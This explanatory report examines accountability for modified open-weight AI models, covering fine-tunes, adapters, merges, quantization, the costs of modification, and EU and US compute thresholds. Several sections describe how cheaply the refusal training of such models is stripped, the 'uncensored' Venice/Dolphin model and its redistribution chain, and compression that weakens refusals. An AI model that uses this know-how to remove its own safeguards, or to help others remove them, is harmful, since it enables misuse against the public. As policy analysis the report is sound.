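# Who answers for modified open-weight AI models when modification is cheap

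## What is a derivative model, and who takes part in making one?

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, run the model on their own hardware, alter it and publish the altered version. A derivative model is one made by changing, merging or compressing the weights of existing models. Some derivatives are made for legal drafting or minority languages, and others answer requests that the original developer had trained the model to refuse. Governments that regulate AI have mostly begun with the companies that train the original models, and it is an open question who should answer for a model that someone else has since changed.

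### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Today's large AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A medium-sized model has about 24 billion weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the second stage, post-training, developers give the model good answers to imitate, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest. This takes less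 computing and a lot of human labour.

Refusal training is the part of post-training in which the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

Companies that keep their weights private can use more safeguards than those that release them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the safeguards they often combine: training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of an acceptable use policy, which is the developer's list of forbidden uses. Screening and enforcement depend on a server that the developer controls. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues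 (2026) point out that safety training is the only protection that still applies once the weights are released.

### Why nobody can recall a release

Bengio and colleagues describe seven degrees of openness, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models that come with their training data and code and no restrictions on use. Most models that people call open source are only open-weight, because the developer does not release the training data or code. Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licence conditions. The distinction between open-source and open-weight matters less to someone who wants to modify a model, because the weights are enough.

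A company that sells access to a closed model can correct it for every user at once, or switch it off. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old files stay wherever people have saved them. Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to a motivated person, who can look for a copy elsewhere.

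*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of models modified to remove refusals, describes an account named Triangle104 that had published 936 compressed copies of such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The account and its models later disappeared from the site, but according to 10a Labs, copies remain elsewhere.

### The kinds of derivative

Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site's instructions for describing an upload, lists four kinds of derivative: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized (compressed) copies. Uploaders themselves name the base model, meaning the released model they started from.

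In a full fine-tune, someone trains the whole model further on a smaller set of examples and publishes a complete new set of weights. A hospital might do this with a large collection of radiological images. The modifier wants to change the model's behaviour, but can change it more than intended. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used training data weakened a model's safeguards.

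An adapter does a similar job with a small file. Its author leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains extra ones, which a user loads together with the base. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, advises beginners who have worked on Google's Gemma model to publish only the adapter and to state the exact version of Gemma used, because the adapter needs its base. An author can also merge the adapter into the base and publish a single full-sized model.

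In a merge, the maker combines the weights of two or more existing models without further training, and the result can behave differently from each of the originals. The example in Hugging Face's instructions combines two community models, InfinityRP-v1-7B and mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4. 10a Labs found people merging uncensored models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning. A merge can therefore have more than one base developer.

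Compression is the awkward case because the people who do it are not trying to change the model's behaviour. They round the weights to coarser values so that the model fits on a laptop or a phone. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes the common form, in which each weight becomes one of sixteen values and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Often a third party makes the compressed copy and usually checks only that it is still capable. People assume without testing that it still refuses the same requests.

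That trust is not always warranted. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format. The milder settings of GGUF, a format popular for running models at home, barely changed how often models refused. But in seven of eleven copies made with two other methods, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of the text held steady or improved. Kaya found shifts in both directions among three small chat models. A compressed Llama-3.2-3B became stricter, complying with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round refusals), against 45.0% for the original. A compressed Qwen2.5-3B became less strict in a stress test. Kadadekar relied on AI judges to label the answers, and the largest models in either study have around seven billion weights, so the size of the effect in bigger models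 remains unclear. Still, someone who only wants a smaller file can unknowingly publish a model whose refusal behaviour has changed.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", copying behaviour without copying weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning text generated by its R1 model. A distilled model is a derivative of its teacher only in a loose sense, because its weights do not come from the teacher and Hugging Face's four categories do not include distillation. But much of the student's new behaviour comes from the teacher, which may not appear anywhere in the student's recorded ancestry.

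### From Mistral to Venice and onward

"Uncensored" models, as their makers call them, are derivatives whose refusal training someone has deliberately removed. The series of contributors to one such model is unusually well documented.

The French company Mistral AI is the base developer, meaning the organisation that trained and released the original model, Mistral-Small-24B. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to 144 AI models, commissioned an uncensored version from the creator of Dolphin, an established family of uncensored models. Dolphin's creator is therefore the modifier, the party that changes someone else's model, although Venice ordered the work. 10a Labs repeats Venice's figure of 2.2% for the new model's refusal rate.

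Dolphin put the finished model, 47.2 gigabytes of files, on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and alter it. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to whoever runs a given model, dates the release to July 9, 2025 in its listing *Venice* (2025). The listing gives the starting point as Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501, a version that Mistral AI had trained to follow instructions. The new model became the default for all users on Venice's own site.

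Redistributors then put 73 repackaged copies of the Venice model on Hugging Face. A redistributor repackages a derivative, usually by compressing it, and publishes it again without intending to change what it does. 10a Labs saw no sign that modifiers and redistributors coordinate. The most active redistributor, an account called mradermacher, takes requests from the public.

Hugging Face is the host here, the platform that stores the files and offers them for download. It encourages repackaging in general by suggesting in its documentation that uploaders add compressed versions for people with limited computing power. Ollama, another host, lets a programmer connect a model to an application with a single command. In applications that use uncensored models, 10a Labs found far more mentions of Ollama than of direct downloads from Hugging Face.

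Application builders come next. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 10a Labs counted 77 projects that use either the Venice model or Venice's paid connection to its hosted models. They include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Some of the 77 may never use the uncensored model, because Venice also sells access to mainstream models through the same connection.

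The last participant is the user, whom the makers hold responsible. In their description of the model, *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*, they compare it to a knife, a gun or a car and tell readers "you are the creator and originator of any content you generate". An account called mrrob5011 has since uploaded the model again with that text.

Dolphin also built a second model for Venice on top of the first, a derivative of a derivative, adding several rounds of training to suit it to role play, according to the page for Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*. The roles overlap as well, since Venice ordered the modification, runs an application on the result and sells access to it for other people's applications.

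### Good reasons to modify a model

Many modifications are unrelated to refusals. Tse and colleagues describe fine-tuning for languages with little training data, for regional conditions, and for specialised professional work that commercial developers might not prioritise. Bengio and colleagues mention medical note-taking. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue that base developers are unlikely to do all of this themselves because they lack both the capacity and the knowledge of each sector.

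Another reason is privacy, since a clinic or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send confidential records to an outside company. The model also works without an internet connection. Some safety research requires the weights, because a researcher who can only query a model over the internet cannot examine what happens inside it. Security teams can adapt a model to look for vulnerabilities and run it on their own systems during an attack.

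Even Dolphin's makers give ordinary business reasons alongside their dislike of refusals. They write that the provider of a closed model can change or withdraw a version that a customer's software depends on, and can see the customer's queries.

How far these benefits justify open release is a separate question, and Z.AI has an interest in the answer because it publishes open-weight models. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. In that report, Bengio and colleagues say this about models not capable enough to be dangerous, and add that the judgement depends on how much risk the decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues omit the condition about capability, although their framework covers models at or near the frontier.

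### Duties at one end, changes at the other

Lawmakers have tended to place duties at the start of the chain. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model (the party legally responsible for a model that can do a wide range of tasks) to supply documentation about it. If the model poses systemic risk under the Act, the provider must also evaluate and secure it. Williams and colleagues consider this a sensible starting point because base developers generally have the resources to reduce risks.

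But behaviour can change at any later link, often at little expense. A base developer may train its model to refuse to help with chemical weapons, perhaps to meet a legal duty, and a modifier can override that training after release. Any tests that Mistral AI ran on Mistral-Small-24B were on a different model from the one that Venice made its default.

Moving the duties further along the chain also creates problems, because a modifier may know little about how the base model was made and may damage its safeguards without noticing. The base developer, however, cannot foresee every change that others will make. Williams and colleagues put the number of modifiers in the thousands, from individuals to multinational companies, and doubt that one set of rules could suit them all. Tse and colleagues observe that open release shifts the work of managing risk towards users and communities. Bengio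 and colleagues, whose report makes no policy recommendations, say only that it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

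## What does it cost to modify an open-weight model?

Someone else has already paid to train the original model, so a modifier pays only for the change, and the cost depends on what that change is. Removing a small model's refusals can cost less than a dollar. Training a model for one new task takes more computing and a good set of examples, and improving it at many tasks at once still takes the budget of a well-funded company.

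### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has become a standard way to make adapters.

The method leaves the original matrix, W, unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside it. In this example, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, while B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Multiplying B by A produces a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which the model adds to W. Each thin matrix contains 65,536 numbers, so the modifier trains 131,072 numbers instead of the 16,777,216 in W, or 0.78% as many.

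When a list of 4,096 numbers, x, reaches this part of the network, the original model computes Wx, while the adapted model computes Wx + BAx. A reduces the list to 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 into 4,096 small corrections. Hu and colleagues also multiply the corrections by a fixed constant. B contains only zeros when training begins, so the adapted model initially behaves just like the original. The training algorithm then adjusts A and B but not W.

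The number 16 is the adapter's rank, which limits the corrections to 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning could use up to 4,096. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a few directions. In GPT-3, where the full rank can be as high as 12,288, they found a rank of one or two could be enough.

### What adapters save in memory

To train a weight, a computer has to store the weight, its latest adjustment and a running record of earlier ones. If the weight is frozen, the computer stores only the weight itself. Hu and colleagues used this to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions and the base model they share would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for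 a hundred full copies.

The frozen weights take up most of the remaining memory. Quantised fine-tuning compresses them to four bits each and trains an ordinary adapter on top. Dettmers (2023) used this method in *QLoRA* to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 48 gigabytes of memory. At the usual 16 bits, the weights alone would have needed 130 gigabytes. *QLoRA*'s best model took 24 hours to train on one GPU.

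*FinLoRA* (2024), a study of models for finance, measured the GPU memory needed to train an adapter. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3 took about 174 gigabytes with its weights stored at eight bits each and 43 at four bits. The 8-billion-weight version took about 31 gigabytes at 16 bits and 8 at four bits, which a gaming computer can provide. Loading a model can briefly require more space. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, describes a 30-billion-weight model that occupies about 18 gigabytes once compressed but needs about 80 gigabytes of disk space and ordinary memory while it loads.

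### How close adapters come to full fine-tuning

The low price of adapters matters because they can perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the two methods on four tasks from customers of Baseten, the AI company where they work. They trained nine models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 5,000 examples per task. Full fine-tuning won or tied all 72 matched comparisons, but usually by very little. The adapters achieved a median 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, measured by how well each model predicted examples it had not seen. They had rank 64 and trained 3.1% to 12.6% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. The gap was also small on a model with 235 billion weights.

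Adapters can fall behind when there is a lot to learn. In earlier research on writing clinical notes, Baseten (2025) found that adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to lag at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above kept up. *SRPO* (2026), a study of training models to reason, reports that an adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition using about a third of the memory. But it cites earlier work in which adapters trailed by 13% after large-scale training on worked answers.

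Adapters seem better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that even adapters with very low ranks can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, perhaps because it requires less capacity.

Two models with equal scores are not necessarily equivalent. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods change the structure of the weights in very different ways. Someone who tests a modified model only on the target task could therefore miss differences in its other behaviour.

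### Counting the computing

Researchers estimate the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run as about 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, split equally among three steps. Running the text through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Sending the error back through the network takes two more, and working out how to adjust each weight takes the last two. Someone training an adapter still has to run the whole model forwards and backwards, but can skip nearly all of the third step because the original weights stay fixed. That leaves about four of the six operations. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* likewise puts the computing at about 67% of full fine-tuning, citing research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Hu and colleagues'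 adapter training on GPT-3 ran about 25% faster than full fine-tuning.

An adapter can cut the number of trainable weights by more than 99% but the computing by only a third. Its main advantage is that fine-tuning can run on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning takes little computing mostly because it uses little text.

Z.AI's GLM-5, a large open-weight model released in February 2026, illustrates the difference. According to its model card, Z.AI pretrained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. It has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion of them for any one token, and the formula uses the smaller number. Pretraining therefore took roughly 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or 6.8 × 10^24, operations.

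Suppose someone trained an adapter for GLM-5 on Baseten's largest set of clinical notes, which had 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each. One pass through those 180 million tokens would take about 2.9 × 10^19 operations (4 × 40 billion × 180 million). That is around 240,000 times less than pretraining, and far too little to reach a legal threshold set at a sizeable share of the original training compute.

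### Removing safeguards

Removing a model's refusals is the cheapest of the three jobs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B in 2023 for under $200 of computing. Gade and colleagues did the same to the 13B version in the paper that introduced the name BadLlama. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) spent less than $0.20 to substantially weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they altered through OpenAI's paid service.

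A year later, the price of modifying a 70-billion-weight model had fallen to under $2.50, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). Modifying Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes on one GPU, while the 8-billion-weight version took five minutes and cost under $0.50. The smaller model could also be modified in half an hour on a free cloud service. By the paper's estimate, the same job had taken hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

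These prices cover only computing, not the researchers' wages or the months or years they spent learning to do the work. Until recently, that expertise was the larger obstacle. Before November 2025, according to 10a Labs, a modifier needed a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a free tool automated the process, and production of uncensored models rose sharply. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says the work once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory but can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. The same report says the process can take as little as a few minutes, though a laptop at that price could hold only a fairly small model.

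A team led by the University of Waterloo and the safety group FAR.AI managed to tamper with all 21 of the popular open-weight models it tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Developers are working on more durable safeguards, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any of them, so a defence can only make tampering take more work.

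Qi and colleagues suggest that modification costs so little because safety training appears to make only fairly superficial changes to a model. The modifier can stop the model refusing requests without adding any capabilities, but a model that is poor at chemistry will still be poor at it afterwards.

### Adding a narrow skill

Teaching a model a new skill requires examples of the task as well as computing time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, on public sets of general instructions cost $17.42 and $37.95 through OpenAI's paid service.

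A rough calculation for an open model gives a similar answer. Training an adapter for an 8-billion-weight model on the 180 million tokens of clinical notes would take about 5.8 × 10^18 operations, or 16 hours on a GPU that sustained 100 trillion operations a second. The price *Badllama 3* reports for its longer run implies a GPU rental rate of at most about $3.30 an hour, so training would cost around $50, not counting failed attempts and testing.

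Modifiers also need less trial and error than they once did. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. O'Neill and colleagues found that a single rate worked well for adapters on every model they tested, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. The results were almost as good as when the rate was tuned separately for each case.

Training examples can be the expensive part of modifying a model. For each of its four tasks, Baseten first worked with the customer to build a reliable test of good work. A model then drafted answers, an automated evaluator gave feedback on their faults, and the model revised each draft until it passed. People don't have to write thousands of answers by hand, but someone who understands the job still has to define a good one. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues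 (2023) expected machine-written examples to make specialised training much cheaper, at a time when researchers disagreed about whether such data helped or harmed a model. They worried that a small group could then train a model to guide the group through a chemical attack.

### Raising general capability

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, announced on August 14, 2026, shows how much a developer can improve an existing model by spending heavily on further training. According to its model card, it has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training".

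GLM-5.3 made large gains over GLM-5.2 in many kinds of work. Its score rose from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and from 26.2 to 48.2 on AutomationBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the score with tools rose from 54.7 to 62.5. The largest proportional gain was on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 29.

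The model card describes the hacking ability as emergent and as having grown faster than Z.AI expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company deliberately had the model practise such tasks in controlled environments.

All this took far more than a weekend with a rented GPU. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter analysis, quotes Z.AI as saying that it used "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". An environment here is a simulated workplace, such as a software project with automatic tests, where the model can practise and receive a score. A developer needs many of them and the systems to run them at scale, which Z.AI had already built for this family of models. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes new infrastructure that lets the model keep generating practice attempts while training continues separately.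 Interconnects also credits the company's skill, built up since its founding in 2019, and its close ties to Tsinghua University.

GLM-5.3 is Z.AI's improvement of its own model, GLM-5.2, rather than an outsider's modification. But *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, points out that GLM-5.2 was already public under the MIT licence, which allows modification. Another company with similar staff, environments and computing could have started from the same weights. It would have avoided the cost of pretraining but still spent a substantial amount.

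### The largest models and the price of a copy

Removing the refusals from a model with 8 billion weights costs almost nothing. But Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of malicious modification among well-resourced groups.

At 16 bits, GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which requires 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed to four bits, they take up about 377 gigabytes, which still requires five such GPUs, not counting the memory needed for computation. noze describes software that runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of memory by fetching parts of the model from disk as needed, but it is slow, and training requires much more computation than answering a question.

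People who modify models seem to respond to these costs. In early September 2026, GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face listed 37 compressed copies and only three fine-tunes, though the weights had been released only recently. 10a Labs found that 41% of the entries in its collection of uncensored models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that runs on consumer hardware. The cost barrier may not last, because the model size needed for a given level of hacking ability is falling, as Interconnects notes.

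The cost of modifying a model also protects less than it seems to, because only one group has to pay it. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. They note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The download is small when the modification is an adapter. *Badllama 3* describes one of less than 100 megabytes that anyone could add to their own copy of Llama 3.

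Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that several people could each train a model for one ability and then combine the results, so that nobody had to pay for the whole. Redistributors lower the cost further for the next user by sharing compressed copies. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 such copies for every original uncensored model.

A user without a machine that can run a very large derivative can rent access to someone else's. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models, according to 10a Labs.

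## Why do compute thresholds miss cheap modifications?

Several AI laws apply only to models whose training used more than a set number of operations. Lawmakers use this compute threshold as a rough measure of what a model can do. But removing a model's refusals mostly changes which requests it fulfills, and takes very little computing. The modification therefore falls far below the thresholds in both Europe and the United States, however much harm the modified model could cause.

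### Why lawmakers count computing

A company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training, because it has to reserve the chips, but it can't test capabilities until there is a model to test. The drafters of the EU AI Act relied on that early estimate when they gave companies two weeks to notify the European Commission after learning that a model would cross the upper threshold.

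Compute is also fairly easy to estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the formula from the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens, and allow an error of 30%. The result combines the size of a model with the amount of training data, so a single threshold can account for both. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable one at present.

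Compute thresholds link training compute to capability through scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with more computing, data and parameters. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls this finding the foundation of training thresholds.

The EU has two main compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion weights on a lot of data typically takes about that many operations. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 such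 models. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it for dangers, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

Companies can rebut both of the EU's presumptions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold.

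### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act allows that a modified model may be a new model, but does not specify when its modifier takes on a provider's duties. In July 2025, the European Commission took the view that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

That test is hard to apply, so the Commission added a numerical threshold. Under this one-third rule, a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as training the original model did.

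Modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it use a fallback value of a third of 10^25 operations if that model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 if it does not. These are the lowest values the ordinary rule could give for a model above the corresponding threshold. Modifiers without the information therefore usually face a stricter cutoff than those with it, and the original developer can change which cutoff applies by keeping its training compute secret.

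The duties that follow are mostly light. A modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. But a modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on the full set of duties for the resulting model, including notifying the Commission. The Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

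The general test and the one-third threshold can conflict. Stripping the refusals from a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon might well be a significant change in systemic risk, even if it costs only a few dollars. The guidelines allow that reading, because the one-third figure is only an indicative criterion and the European Commission promises to assess cases individually. But the Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The maker of an uncensored model could reasonably conclude from this that it has no provider duties. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

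### A worked example

Meta's Llama 3 70B has roughly 70 billion weights and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. For a model of that scale, the formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations.

Suppose a company fine-tunes all 70 billion of the model's parameters on 10 million tokens of its own documents. That takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or 4.2 × 10^18 operations. The company would have to do 500,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

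In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the company's job takes about two and a half hours on one chip, and reaching the threshold takes 1.2 million hours. At the rental rate of $3.30 an hour used in the previous section, the job costs about $8 and reaching the threshold costs about $3.9 million.

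Removing refusals takes even less compute. *Badllama 3* reports doing this to Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes. An H100 running at peak speed would perform only about 2.7 × 10^18 operations in that time, and the threshold is nearly 800,000 times higher. Even the fallback value for an ordinary model, 3.3 × 10^22, is more than 12,000 times higher.

The number of weights appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels out. Someone who fine-tunes a whole model therefore reaches the one-third threshold only by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which here means 5 trillion. Training an adapter takes about four operations per weight and token instead of six, so reaching the threshold that way would take 7.5 trillion tokens.

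The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid disadvantaging people who modify small models. It argues that training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so the threshold should rise with model size. This reasoning holds for models trained on similar amounts of text, but developers now train some small models on enormous amounts. The guidelines' examples include a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 36 trillion tokens and one with 2.5 billion weights trained on 12 trillion. A modifier would need to train on 12 trillion tokens to become the provider of the smaller model and 4 trillion for the larger one.

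The one-third line also rises with the base model's total training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the line is 3.3 × 10^25. A company that used 3 × 10^25 operations to improve somebody else's model of this kind would fall short of the line. A new model trained from scratch with the same compute would be well over the systemic-risk threshold, even though the improved model would probably be more capable.

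### Changes that need no training

Compression and merging can alter a model without any training. A redistributor who publishes a compressed copy therefore cannot reach the one-third compute threshold, even if the copy refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original, as some of Kadadekar's compressed models did.

The European Commission's rules for counting compute are hard to reconcile for merged models, which combine the weights of existing ones. The Commission asks developers to include the compute used for all the original models in the cumulative total. A merge of two models like the one in the example would therefore total 1.26 × 10^25 operations, enough for a presumption of systemic risk, though someone could make it on an ordinary computer. Under the one-third rule, the same person seems to have used no training compute and so would not become a provider. The Commission does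 not explain how the two rules apply together.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The developer can leave the compute used to train the teacher out of the cumulative total, but must include the compute used to generate the outputs if they are not publicly available. Generating them usually takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher.

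### Why the Commission set the line so high

The European Commission presents the high threshold as a deliberate choice to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. In its guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking, since modifiers may use more compute in future.

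If the purpose of a compute threshold is to find unusually capable models, it makes sense to leave most fine-tuning out. Pistillo and Villalobos write that fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's general capabilities without raising them much, although it can make a large difference on narrow tasks. A threshold low enough to cover the $8 job in the example would also cover a clinic adapting a model to its own notes.

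A lower threshold might also reach the wrong people. The Act's duties apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing. A hospital software company clearly meets that condition, but a hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model may not. The company is also easy to identify and would probably comply.

The Commission considered a much lower line in its draft of April 2025, which the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) summarises. The draft set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 operations and the line for its modifiers at a third of that, whatever the size of the original model. A company modifying the 70-billion-weight model would have crossed that line after training on about 8 billion tokens, for around $6,000, which a small business with a large archive could afford. The final line for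 the same model is more than 600 times higher, but removing the model's refusals takes less than a thousandth of the compute needed to reach even the draft line.

The Commission's defence is therefore convincing for ordinary business fine-tuning. It is weaker for uncensored models, because their makers also use little compute and so are exempt, just as the clinic is.

### What has changed since enforcement began

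The EU's rules for AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The one-third rule appears unchanged. The Commission's page for *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still has the July 18, 2025 version. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act six days before enforcement began. It mainly delays duties for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that produce non-consensual sexual images, and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. The one-third rule is in the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

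Governments have argued more about the 10^25 threshold. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended regular reviews to keep the threshold effective.

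In early 2026 the Commission listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold.

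A higher threshold would loosen the rules for modifiers too. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, fewer base models would count as posing systemic risk, so fewer modifiers could face the full duties. The fallback value for the remaining systemic-risk models would also rise tenfold.

### How American states treat later training

California nearly adopted a rule for modifiers before the EU had one. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, a fine-tuned version of such a model would have become a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

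Below that threshold, fine-tuned copies, unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were all "covered model derivatives". SB 1047 required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. It therefore made someone answerable for cheap modifications, which the EU's one-third rule does not do by itself. Almost no one could have reached the 3 × 10^25 figure, either. At the H100 speed and price used above, that much computing would have cost about $56 million, so the $10 million condition would have mattered only if computing prices fell steeply.

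In his veto message, Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which again sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under its definition of a frontier model, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

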